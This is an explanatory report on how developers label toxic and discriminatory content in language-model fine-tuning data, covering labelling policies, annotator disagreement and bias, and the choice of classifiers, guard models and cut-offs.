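# Classifier-Based Labelling of Toxic and Discriminatory Content in Language Model Fine-Tuning

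## How toxicity labels enter fine-tuning

A language model learns to write by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, and it picks up insults, slurs and stereotypes from them. Developers can try to reduce this content in the model's answers through fine-tuning, the later, smaller rounds of training for which they choose the examples. Even these rounds contain more text than people can read, so developers use a labelling classifier, a second model that gives each text a score or category for whether it breaks a written definition of unacceptable content. That definition and its rules for hard cases are called the labelling policy.

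Depending on the label, developers may then delete the example, mark it, rewrite it, or use the classifier's score as a training signal. A wrong label changes what the model learns, and the change can easily go unnoticed because nobody reads most of the examples.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The first and by far the largest round of training is pretraining. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and 4,096 of them make about 3,000 words, according to *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model. A pretrained model can continue any text but has had little practice in answering requests.

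Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For the Olmo 3 family, this set came to 45 billion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). That is under one per cent of the pretraining text. A basic example pairs a prompt with an answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the answer when given the prompt. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call these "instruction" and "output" in *CuratorKIT*, an open-source library for preparing such data. Other examples pair one prompt with two answers, a preferred one and a rejected one. Developers usually run several kinds of training in a row. For example, in *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) used prompt-and-answer examples first, then reinforcement learning, and then training on preferences.

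Safety fine-tuning aims to make a model produce less harmful output. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a core but fragile component of modern language models, as some researchers argue that it restrains a model's abilities without removing them. Developers often combine it with filtering of the pretraining data. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed harmful material from the pretraining text, trained a separate safety version of the model with its own training data, and then merged its behaviour with that of a more capable version.

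The fine-tuning set for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model holds 2,268,468 examples. About 89,600 of them, or four per cent, come from three collections made for safety. The rest, which includes mathematics, code and general chat, can also contain toxic text, since about 83,000 prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. At one minute per example, one person would need almost 38,000 hours, or nineteen years of full-time work, to read the whole set, and many examples would take longer.

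People therefore label a sample of the data, and a classifier labels the full dataset. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes this process in the first Apertus project. Volunteers labelled a sample of the fine-tuning data in a web application, and the developers tested several classifiers against those labels. They chose one built on the language model Qwen3-32B and used it to label the complete dataset. Their safety-related filtering included checks for ideologically sensitive material, among others, but the same division of labour applies to toxicity.

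### One example, from score to test

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains a prompt asking for a note to a neighbour who plays loud music at night. The answer is a serviceable note that also calls the neighbour a moron. (The example and its scores are invented.)

In the pipeline that Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe, text goes first to Detoxify, an open-source classifier that scores it on six kinds of toxicity. The pipeline uses only the highest of the six scores. In the sample configuration, a text passes if that score is below 0.1 and is rejected if it is above 0.5. Anything in between can go to a larger language model for another check. For example, if a text scores 0.8 for insult, the pipeline rejects it and writes the reason to a file where someone can check it later.

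A person chose the cut-off, which is the score above which a text counts as toxic. If the note had only called the neighbour inconsiderate and scored 0.3, this pipeline would have sent it for the second opinion. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study of publicly shared chatbot conversations, used Detoxify with a single cut-off of 0.1, which would label the milder note toxic.

If the classifier flags the note and the developer deletes flagged examples before training, the model is not trained on it. If the classifier misses it, training makes the model slightly more likely to answer such requests with an insult. The developer then tests the trained model on new prompts, often using another classifier to judge the answers.

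Toxicity labels can be used in the training data, the reward and the test. In the data, they can change which examples the model learns from or the form those examples take. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training strengthens the ones that score well, so a toxicity score can become part of the reward the model learns to maximise, sometimes through a reward model trained to grade answers. In testing, developers use the labels to judge whether the training worked.

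*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment that uses labels at the first and last of these points. The researchers took Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, used a small language model to judge the content, and removed the worst 20%, close to 188,000 examples. They fine-tuned a model on the remainder and used a different classifier, from the HarmBench safety benchmark, to sort its responses into safe and unsafe. For comparison, they also trained on the full dataset and on a version with a random 20% removed. The random removal served as a control because losing a fifth of the data could change a model's behaviour regardless of the data's content.

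Later projects also reuse existing toxicity labels. To get realistic conversations, *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) started from the part of a 4.8-million-conversation release of WildChat that had already passed a toxicity filter. It then removed more conversations by searching for particular strings, including the names of four characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*, which it used to exclude one prolific user. That search would also have removed other users' harmless conversations that mentioned those characters.

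### Counting the errors

Imagine that a classifier has labelled 100 texts and that careful readers, applying the labelling policy correctly, have then checked every one.

| | Breaks the policy | Acceptable | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as toxic | 4 | 4 (over-flagging) | 8 |
| Not flagged | 1 (missed harm) | 91 | 92 |
| All texts | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all texts that break the policy, here 5 in 100. Precision is the share of flagged texts that break the policy, here 4 of 8, or 50%. Recall is the share of policy-breaking texts that the classifier flags, here 4 of 5, or 80%. Over-flagging means labelling acceptable text as toxic, and missed harm is harmful text labelled safe.

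Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier when toxic text is rare. The classifier labels 95 of the 100 texts correctly, but so would one that flagged nothing.

Precision also depends as much on the data as on the classifier. If the same classifier, with the same error rates on each kind of text, is given 100 texts of which half are toxic, it flags 40 of the 50 toxic texts and about 2 of the 50 acceptable ones, so its precision rises to 95%. This matters because developers often train and check classifiers on balanced data. For its pretraining filter, *Apertus* built training sets that were half toxic, held back a tenth of that data to pick the best version of each classifier, and then removed the 5% of web documents with the highest scores in each of nine languages. If only 2% of the documents in a language were toxic, at least three in every five removals in that language would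 have been mistakes.

Base rates of toxicity in real conversations seem to be low. Four researchers labelled chatbot prompts by hand for LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023), and fewer than 7% of prompts count as unsafe in the version of that dataset described in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026). In the conversations that Yan and colleagues collected, Detoxify flagged 4.1% of the users' messages and 1.6% of the chatbots', while OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.9% of the users' and 3.2% of the chatbots', so the two tools give different results on which side was toxic more often. These flagging rates equal the base rates only if each tool's false positives and false negatives cancel out.

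If the small error rates in the table held for the 2.27 million Olmo 3 examples, the classifier would flag about 91,000 acceptable examples and fail to flag about 23,000 toxic ones.

Missed harm is harder to find than over-flagging. In the table, a reviewer can find the over-flagged texts by reading the 8 that were flagged, but has to read the other 92 to find the one that was missed. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), which released a million chatbot conversations, describes a partial check of this kind that found many potentially harmful conversations OpenAI's moderation service had not flagged. When a report gives a classifier's precision but not its recall, the reason may be that nobody read the unflagged texts.

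These counts assume that the policy defines what is harmful, but "toxicity" often covers several different problems. Toxic wording is rude, insulting or threatening language, whoever it is aimed at. Discriminatory content attacks, demeans or stereotypes people for belonging to a group, and it can be polite. Unequal treatment occurs when a model answers comparable people differently because of their group, for instance by recommending a loan for one applicant but not for another with the same finances. It may not be visible in any single answer, so a classifier that reads one example at a time has a fair chance of detecting an insult but almost no chance of detecting unequal treatment.

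### From news comments to training data

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the best-known of these classifiers, Perspective API, in 2017 as a free service that scored online comments for toxicity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) links its success to its timing, since online harassment had surged and Germany had just passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. Publishers including the *New York Times* and Vox Media built the service into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition suits comment sections well enough, but it is less clear what it means for a chatbot's answer to a single user.

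Language model developers adopted Perspective, Jigsaw's forum moderation tool. In 2020, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released RealToxicityPrompts, a set of half-sentences designed to provoke a model into toxic completions, and used Perspective to score the results. Developers also ran training data through Perspective and removed what it flagged. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, described both uses in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* and warned that developers can easily remove too much. People harass some groups online so often that deleting toxic text can also delete much of the ordinary discussion of those groups.

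Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, which closes at the end of 2026. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of these papers and to evaluate language models in 61. Detoxify, the open-source alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so its scores also reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

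A comment and a fine-tuning example are different kinds of text. A user can ask for something vicious in mild language, and a good answer may have to quote an insult to explain it. Researchers gradually began to label conversations instead. The LMSYS dataset of 2023 was an early attempt, restricted to English and to the first exchange of each conversation. *WildGuard* (2024) used a training set of 86,759 items, made up of 48,783 prompts on their own and 37,976 prompts with an answer, to train a guard model, which is a language model that judges prompts and answers against a list of harm categories. Developers also reuse such data for fine-tuning. The Olmo 3 fine-tuning set, for example, takes more than 38,000 of its prompts from the WildGuard collection.

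### How much labelled data exists, and in which languages

Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) give the fullest count of open safety data in *SafetyPrompts*. They started with a public list of 44 datasets, asked other researchers for suggestions, and followed references until they had 144, all published between June 2018 and December 2024. Nine date from 2020 or earlier, 43 from 2023, and 59 from 2024. The review covers only data that anyone can download, so it understates what companies hold. Of 16 major model releases that reported safety results, 11 relied at least partly on undisclosed data.

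The total of 144 datasets overstates how much is available for fine-tuning, since 112 were meant for evaluation and only 6 consist of good exchanges between users and models made specifically for training. Very few contain natural conversations, and about half are hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them. Röttger and colleagues add that the growing interest in users who deliberately try to break a model's safeguards leaves out vulnerable users with no bad intent.

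Of the 144 datasets, 113 (78.5%) are only in English and 10 are only in Chinese. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French each have one single-language dataset, and the remaining 16 combine English with other languages. One of these 16 covers 106 languages through automatic translation from English, but speakers of a language may not use, or even recognise, a translated insult.

The review stops at the end of 2024 and newer datasets have appeared since, but *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the figure of 113 out of 144 and adds that only a few papers have dealt with multilingual data for training, as opposed to testing. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) reports an audit of 20 datasets, one language at a time, covering 25 language portions in all. The audit checked where the texts came from, who had labelled them and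 how far the labellers agreed. Researchers carried it out because model developers cite figures for a whole collection as evidence of safety in each language it contains. A developer fine-tuning a model for Hausa speakers, for example, would need to know who labelled the Hausa examples, and an average over a dozen languages would not show this.

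## Defining toxic and discriminatory content for labelling

Before anyone can label fine-tuning examples in any language, someone has to write down what the labels mean. Most labelling classifiers learn from labelled texts rather than from this policy itself. If the policy does not separate two kinds of content, or the annotators ignored the difference, the classifier cannot learn it from the labels.

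*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), a study of Perspective API, describes how the *New York Times* gave Jigsaw 16 million moderated reader comments, along with the tags its moderators had given to rejected comments. According to a former community editor, most rejections came under a single tag, "inflammatory", and the moderators would probably have used finer tags if they had known that the tags would later be used to train a model. A model trained on these tags can estimate whether a moderator would have called a comment inflammatory, but not whether the problem was racism or a personal insult.

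### How a policy is written

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI wrote the policy behind its moderation service. The policy has five broad categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Hateful content is abusive content that targets people "because of their group identities", and it has four subcategories. One covers threats and calls for violence, and another covers derogatory stereotypes and support for hateful statements. The other two cover acceptable texts that could be mistaken for hate, namely neutral statements that mention a group and hate speech that someone quotes in order to comment on it. With these two subcategories, annotators don't each have to decide for themselves how to label a quotation.

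First drafts of definitions have gaps, so OpenAI held regular sessions to review ambiguous texts and cases where its outside annotators disagreed with its own auditors, then added examples and tightened the definitions. Markov and colleagues found that imprecise instructions made annotators rely on their own judgement, which produced inconsistent labels that were harder for the model to learn from. The subcategories reduced disagreement among annotators even though the classifier reports only some of them. It returns one score for all hateful content and a second for threats and calls for violence, so stereotypes have no separate score.

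Policies have since become much longer. The one for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a multilingual guard model, has 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. That is too many for an annotator to remember, but the developers used the subcategories to generate training examples and to check coverage. Each policy file on a harmful subject also lists harmless cases close to the boundary, and 17 of the 46 files cover only harmless content.

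Developers can also start from a public standard. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small classifier with seven categories, most of them drawn from the 12 hazards in AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The argument for using a standard is that it makes results from different systems comparable. However, the developers merged hazards because some had too few training examples, so the classifier cannot distinguish between hazards that share a category.

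Some guard models read the policy each time they judge a text. *SingGuard* (2026) has a default policy with more than 80 types of risk, which a developer can narrow, extend or replace without retraining the model. This suits a team whose rules are still changing, but Hartmann and colleagues object that it lets whoever writes the prompt define unsafe content, and that people rarely track prompt versions. A developer who labels a fine-tuning set this way should store the exact policy text with the labels, since otherwise nobody can later establish what "unsafe" meant.

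### Four definitions compared

Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity, given earlier, combines a comment's tone ("rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable") with its likely effect (making people leave the discussion). The definition does not depend on who the target is, or whether there is one.

Hate speech differs from toxicity because it has to target people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion, and it need not be rude. Researchers have still often used toxicity scores to measure hate speech or political incivility. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test of this practice on tweets by members of the US Congress. Measured against human labels of incivility, Perspective's scores reached an F1 of at most 0.33 at any cut-off, where F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

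Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, wrote a definition for a different kind of text. They wanted to filter old books and newspapers for pretraining, and an existing toxicity classifier had given a Bible passage about dietary law a score of 0.99 out of 1. Their dataset, ToxicCommons, contains two million passages scored on five dimensions: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, ability, and violence. Each dimension has a scale from 0 to 3:

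| Score | Condition for bias against a group |
|---|---|
| 0 | The text mentions stereotypes "in an objective way" |
| 1 | It "implies biased beliefs" without stating them |
| 2 | It "clearly expresses biased beliefs", but not very aggressively, and does not promote them |
| 3 | It "overtly promotes hatred" or the superiority of one group, or describes stereotypes persuasively |

The instructions tell the annotator to look for implicit bias and not to score "the amount of vulgar language used", which counts heavily in many toxicity classifiers.

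NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* lists the 14 hazard categories of Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in 2025. Most concern crimes, weapons, self-harm, sexual content (with a separate category for the sexual exploitation of children) or bad advice. The hate category covers answers that "demean or dehumanize people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics", including caste and serious disease. No category covers ordinary rudeness. Using Llama Guard 4 to check that a fine-tuning set is free of toxic content therefore misses most of what Jigsaw means by "toxic".

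### "And" in the definition, "or" in the instructions

Perspective's training labels do not match Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity, which requires a comment to be both offensive in tone and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Rieder and Skop quote the annotators' instructions, which describe a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that either condition was enough.

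Suppose a rude joke between friends drives nobody away, while a courteous argument that members of some religion should not hold public office could well drive away those members. On a strict reading of the public definition neither is toxic, but under the instruction both are. The instruction also changes "likely" to "somewhat likely", which lowers the threshold again. A developer who has read only the public definition should expect Perspective to flag more than the definition suggests.

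The part of the definition about people leaving is in itself doubtful. Jigsaw developed the idea after meeting women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, and supported it with a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. But Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. They also cite observational studies in which hostility towards an opposing group was the strongest predictor of shares on Facebook and Twitter, and toxic Twitter conversations had larger and deeper reply trees.

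These findings are consistent with the survey. Harassment may silence the people it targets while holding everyone else's attention, and time spent on a site is a poor measure of who feels able to speak. But the findings mean that whether a comment drives people away depends on the reader, so an annotator who sees only the text has to guess whether it will.

### Three texts under three definitions

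The texts in this table are invented, and the labels come from applying each definition as written. A real classifier might well label them differently.

| Text | Jigsaw's public definition | ToxicCommons | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History lesson: "In the 1880s, American newspapers called a Chinese man a 'Chinaman', which is now a slur." | Not toxic | 0 on every dimension | Safe |
| "Women make wonderful colleagues, though few of them have the mind for engineering." | Unclear: polite, but arguably disrespectful | 2 for gender | Hate, if the annotator thinks it demeans women |
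| "Your essay is crap and so are you." | Toxic | 0 on every dimension | Safe |

OpenAI's policy would cover both the insult and the stereotype, since it includes a category for harassment and lists derogatory stereotypes under hate. Of the other definitions, only Jigsaw's clearly covers the insult, and only the ToxicCommons scale clearly covers the stereotype. A developer who wants to remove both kinds of text needs either a policy that explicitly includes both or two classifiers.

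Small changes in wording can also affect the scores. If the insult had been "moron", as in the earlier note to the neighbour, an annotator could give it a score for ability, because the ToxicCommons instructions include attributing a disability to someone as an insult. The stereotype would pass the filter despite its score of 2, because Arnett and colleagues treat a total of up to 3 across the five scores as "no toxicity" if no single score is above 2. They chose this lenient rule to avoid losing too much historical text.

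People can mislabel a quoted slur, a seemingly easy case, even with the rule in front of them. Arnett and colleagues published their own hand-made labels for a set of passages, including an old newspaper article about work in the American South that puts a racial slur in quotation marks. The annotators wrote that the article describes the racial division of labour "in an objective way" and is critical of it, which is a 0 on their scale, but they gave it a 2. They also gave a 3 to a column of exercise tips for women, on the grounds that it ties women's value to their appearance. A passage with white supremacist ideas about racial purity received the same score.

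### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, people apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it, while in descriptive annotation they give their own opinion, and the dataset works like a detailed survey.

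Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
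|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If *P* is the observed agreement and *E* the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*P* − *E*) / (1 − *E*), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the first group, the published figures imply that chance alone would give about 67% agreement, so the annotators' 74% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.2.

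The third group's result is worrying because its members agreed no more than people who were simply giving their opinions. Many labelling projects give annotators, or a language model, a definition of one or two sentences and treat the resulting labels as applications of a rule. This result suggests that they are mostly collecting opinions. However, the experiment was small, and high agreement shows only that people applied the guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines were good.

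Which approach is better depends on what the labels are for. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends strict guidelines for a content moderation system and a looser definition where the aim is to capture a range of views. Deleting fine-tuning examples is closer to moderation, because someone has to be able to defend each deletion, and without a rule they can't tell a mistake from a difference of opinion. Annotators' opinions are more useful when a developer needs to know which groups of users would object to an answer, for instance to decide what the rule should be.

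Even with a rule, the form of the question affects the labels. Annotators can be asked whether a text contains an insult, with software then applying the rule that insults are forbidden, or they can be asked directly whether the text breaks the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared the two approaches on texts and images. They used four invented codes, one of them for online comments, with 2,000 items per code and 20 annotators per item for each version of the question. For all four codes, asking about features produced more violations than asking about the rule directly. Models trained on the answers about features also found more violations than people did.

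For comments, the average gap was under 8 percentage points, compared with 15 to 20 for school meals and pets. Only 3.5% of individual comments received significantly different labels, but this rose to about 10% when the annotators looking for features knew that the aim was to judge whether the comments were respectful. The effect is modest, but it consistently leads towards over-flagging, and developers can avoid it without extra work by asking annotators the question they want answered.

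Annotators can also record which rule they applied to each text, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. Most projects lose this information. With it, a developer who changes the rule on quoted slurs can find the examples labelled under that rule and relabel only those.

### How annotators' identities and beliefs change the labels

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people in the United States about their politics and beliefs and had them rate 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. People who scored higher on a standard scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, so the scale accounts for about a quarter of the variation between annotators. Conservatives also found these posts less offensive (−0.37), while people who thought hate speech does serious harm found them more offensive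 (0.45).

Race itself mattered less. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. Recruiting a racially balanced group of annotators therefore does not necessarily balance the beliefs that affect the labels.

A second study, closer to ordinary labelling work, had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six annotators per post. The main associations were in the same direction as before but weaker. Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with people's ratings, and on anti-Black posts the scores were closer to the ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs. Annotators with these beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less toxic and posts in African American English as more toxic, which contributes to the wrongful flagging of that dialect.

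What people consider toxic also varies with their experience. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Those who identified as LGBTQ+, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. People also disagree about some kinds of content much more than others. Röttger and colleagues cite a study across eight countries in which views on sexually explicit language differed widely, while people in all eight considered support for mass murder very harmful.

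Sap and colleagues asked for opinions, so detailed rules would presumably shrink these differences, but they would not remove them. Every policy has gaps that annotators fill with their own judgement, so it helps to publish who the annotators were. Jigsaw did not do this for Perspective, and Hartmann and colleagues note that outsiders can measure the tool's biases but cannot tell whether they come from the annotators, the instructions or the choice of texts.

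### What to do when annotators disagree

Dataset developers usually combine annotators' labels into one, often by majority vote. For Perspective's main toxicity model, at least ten crowd workers rated each comment, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into a single label. This filters out careless mistakes, but also the views of annotators in the minority. In the second study by Sap and colleagues, two of the six annotators for each post were Black. If both had found a post racist and the other four had not, a majority vote would have labelled it not racist.

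An expert can instead decide which label is correct. OpenAI treated its auditors' labels as correct when it measured the quality of its annotators' work. This suits rule-based labelling, where Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. The drawback is that every label then depends on how a few people read the policy, so the choice of experts matters.

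The third option is to keep every rater's answer. Jigsaw later released the individual ratings of almost 9,000 people, with 3 to 10 raters for most comments. As VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* explains, if 7 of 10 raters call a comment toxic, a model can learn to predict a 70% chance that a reader will find it toxic. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to give scores that similarly reflect how far people agree.

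However, ten raters give only a rough estimate. If 7 of 10 randomly chosen people call a comment toxic, the share in the whole population could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Röttger and colleagues think a representative spread of opinion takes dozens or hundreds of annotators per text, which is feasible for 15 posts but not for a whole fine-tuning set.

A developer eventually has to keep or delete each example, so they need some rule for combining its labels. But storing the individual labels costs almost nothing and lets the developer try a different rule later without paying for the labelling again.

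### The people who do the labelling

Crowd workers do most of this work, through small paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Professional moderators, contractors and researchers do the rest. The work involves reading abuse for hours, and Rieder and Skop note that moderators who do it risk serious psychological harm. One of their interviewees valued software that sorts comments by score before anyone reads them, because it relieved moderators of the constant feeling that "something awful might be there". Exposure can also affect the labels, since a moderately offensive comment may seem harmless after a run of vicious ones.

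Using a language model as the annotator spares people most of this. Arnett and colleagues had Llama 3.1 label all two million ToxicCommons passages, partly for this reason and partly because they could not afford to have people check them. They expected the labels to be only slightly less accurate. But they had only 15 hand-labelled passages for comparison, and those labels were not entirely consistent. One passage reports a fight between Native American men and a shopkeeper. Its human score for origin is 0 in their list of human labels but 2 in their comparison of models. Llama 3.1 gave it 3 for origin and 3 for race, for which the human score was 0. Fifteen passages were too few to show whether such differences were rare.

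Some people still have to read the material, at least to check the model, and those best able to recognise an attack are often its targets. Röttger and colleagues mention a project in which women journalists labelled harassment aimed at themselves. The journalists probably understood the messages better than any crowd worker would have, but they had to reread the harassment to label it.

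## Choosing a classifier and setting its cut-off

Developers can apply a labelling policy to a whole fine-tuning set using a small text encoder, a guard model with built-in categories, or a language model that reads the policy each time. These options differ in cost and in how easily a developer can change the rules, but each requires someone to decide which scores or verdicts count as toxic.

### Small text encoders

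An encoder is a language model that turns text into numbers instead of writing more text. Given the earlier note that calls a neighbour a moron, it splits the text into tokens and calculates an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the whole note. Texts with similar content and tone tend to get similar lists. A scoring layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. During training, software compares these scores with human labels and adjusts the weights until toxic texts score high and acceptable ones score low.

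Detoxify, a classifier of this type, covers seven languages. Hartmann and colleagues quote a warning in its documentation that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe the toxicity classifiers used for Apertus in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*. For each of nine languages, they trained a separate two-layer network to score embeddings from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder. They used training data that was half toxic, and removed the highest-scoring 5% of web documents in each language.

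The labels came mainly from ToxicCommons, the collection of historical passages. Toxic passages were scarce, so the Apertus developers replaced the dataset's lenient rule with a stricter one that counts any total score above 0 as toxic. The earlier remark that few women have the mind for engineering would pass under the original rule but count as toxic under the stricter one. Two classifiers trained on the same dataset can therefore have quite different definitions of toxicity.

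This was pretraining data, and the developers applied the filter to only part of it. They exempted code, mathematics and two collections of educational web pages, which they considered already filtered. One of the two collections supplied the English web text for the first stage of training.

Removing a fixed share of the data, such as 5%, only requires the scores to rank texts correctly. The drawback is that the share stays the same however much of the data is toxic. If 10% of the documents in a language are toxic, removing 5% leaves at least half of the toxic ones in.

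The rule also needs more care in fine-tuning, where the datasets are much smaller. Five per cent of the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set would be about 113,000 examples, more than its developers took from safety collections in total. Many of those safety examples contain a harmful request followed by a good answer, so they could easily be among the highest-scoring texts.

### Guard models with built-in categories

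A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned on labelled conversations. It receives a prompt and its answer in a fixed template and outputs a short verdict such as "unsafe", often with the category of harm. Developers can use the probability the model assigned to "unsafe" as a score. Because the model receives the prompt along with the answer, it is more likely to recognise when an answer repeats a slur only to explain it.

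A classifier's categories come from its training, and developers can't always change them. Llama Guard 4 applies its own policy by default, but a developer can replace the categories through a setting in the software that runs the model (*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, 2026). Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, keeps its fixed categories even when it receives another policy (*AdaGuard*, 2026).

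Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Strict mode counts a controversial text as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe, so the two modes work like a cut-off with two positions. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calculates the model's average score using whichever mode did better on each benchmark. A developer labelling a new dataset has to choose a mode without knowing which will do better, and can expect somewhat worse results.

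*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026), released in November 2026, combines the two designs. It is a cut-down large language model with scoring layers in place of the part that writes text. It reads a conversation and returns 14 scores, one per category of harm. A panel of language models produced most of its direct training labels, and the panel agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of answers.

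### Models that read the policy

A policy-reading classifier applies rules that the developer supplies along with each text. Any capable general language model can do this, and the first Apertus project used Qwen3-32B to label its fine-tuning data. Several companies have also trained models specifically for this task.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons in writing about the policy before it labels the content. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with definitions, criteria for both labels and four to six short examples close to the boundary between them. The model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but 400 to 600 tokens seemed to work best in early tests. Giving it several policies at once makes it slightly less accurate. A long policy written for human annotators therefore needs to be shortened, and the developer should check that the short version still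 produces the same labels.

Shieldstral, a model from the French company Mistral AI, turns the policy into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence. As *Shieldstral* (2026) explains, the model gives the words "yes" and "no" each a number, *z*, and the score is

*s* = exp(*z*<sub>yes</sub>) / (exp(*z*<sub>yes</sub>) + exp(*z*<sub>no</sub>)).

If "yes" gets 2 and "no" gets 0, the score is 0.88, which is above the default cut-off of 0.5. To teach the model to follow the question, its developers paired the same harmful text with different questions. For example, a message about setting fire to a house full of sleeping people is a "yes" for physical violence but a "no" for a different category of harm.

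The drawback is that a policy with many categories needs many questions. For a policy with ten labels, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* ran Shieldstral ten times on each post. Newer "decision models" avoid this by scoring several categories at once. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, present one that is fast enough for live chat. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) announces another and says its cost stays roughly constant as the number of questions grows.

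The main open models at the end of 2026 include the following.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Policy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12 billion | Built in, replaceable | *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | Up to 8 billion | Built in | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | October 2025 | 21 or 117 billion | Supplied by the developer | OpenAI |
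| Shieldstral | August 2026 | 3 billion | Supplied as a question | *Shieldstral* |
| PolicyLM | October 2026 | 1.7 billion | Supplied by the developer | Ponak and colleagues |
| Iris Content Guard | November 2026 | 28.7 billion, of which 3.2 billion run per token | Built in | Ovalle and colleagues |

### Cost and accuracy

Total computation matters more than speed when labelling fine-tuning data, because the labels aren't needed within milliseconds. Ovalle and colleagues found that seven other open models needed between 2 and 14 times as much computation per text as Iris. Much of the difference comes from written reasoning. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard wrote an average of 1,758 tokens per text. At that rate, it would write about four billion tokens to label the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set.

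More reasoning does not always give better labels. When Ovalle and colleagues allowed each model to flag at most 5% of safe requests, Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, caught 66.1% of harmful requests at its highest reasoning setting and 70.6% at a low one. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning did not consistently improve NVIDIA's guard model either, although it helps people check why the model gave a label.

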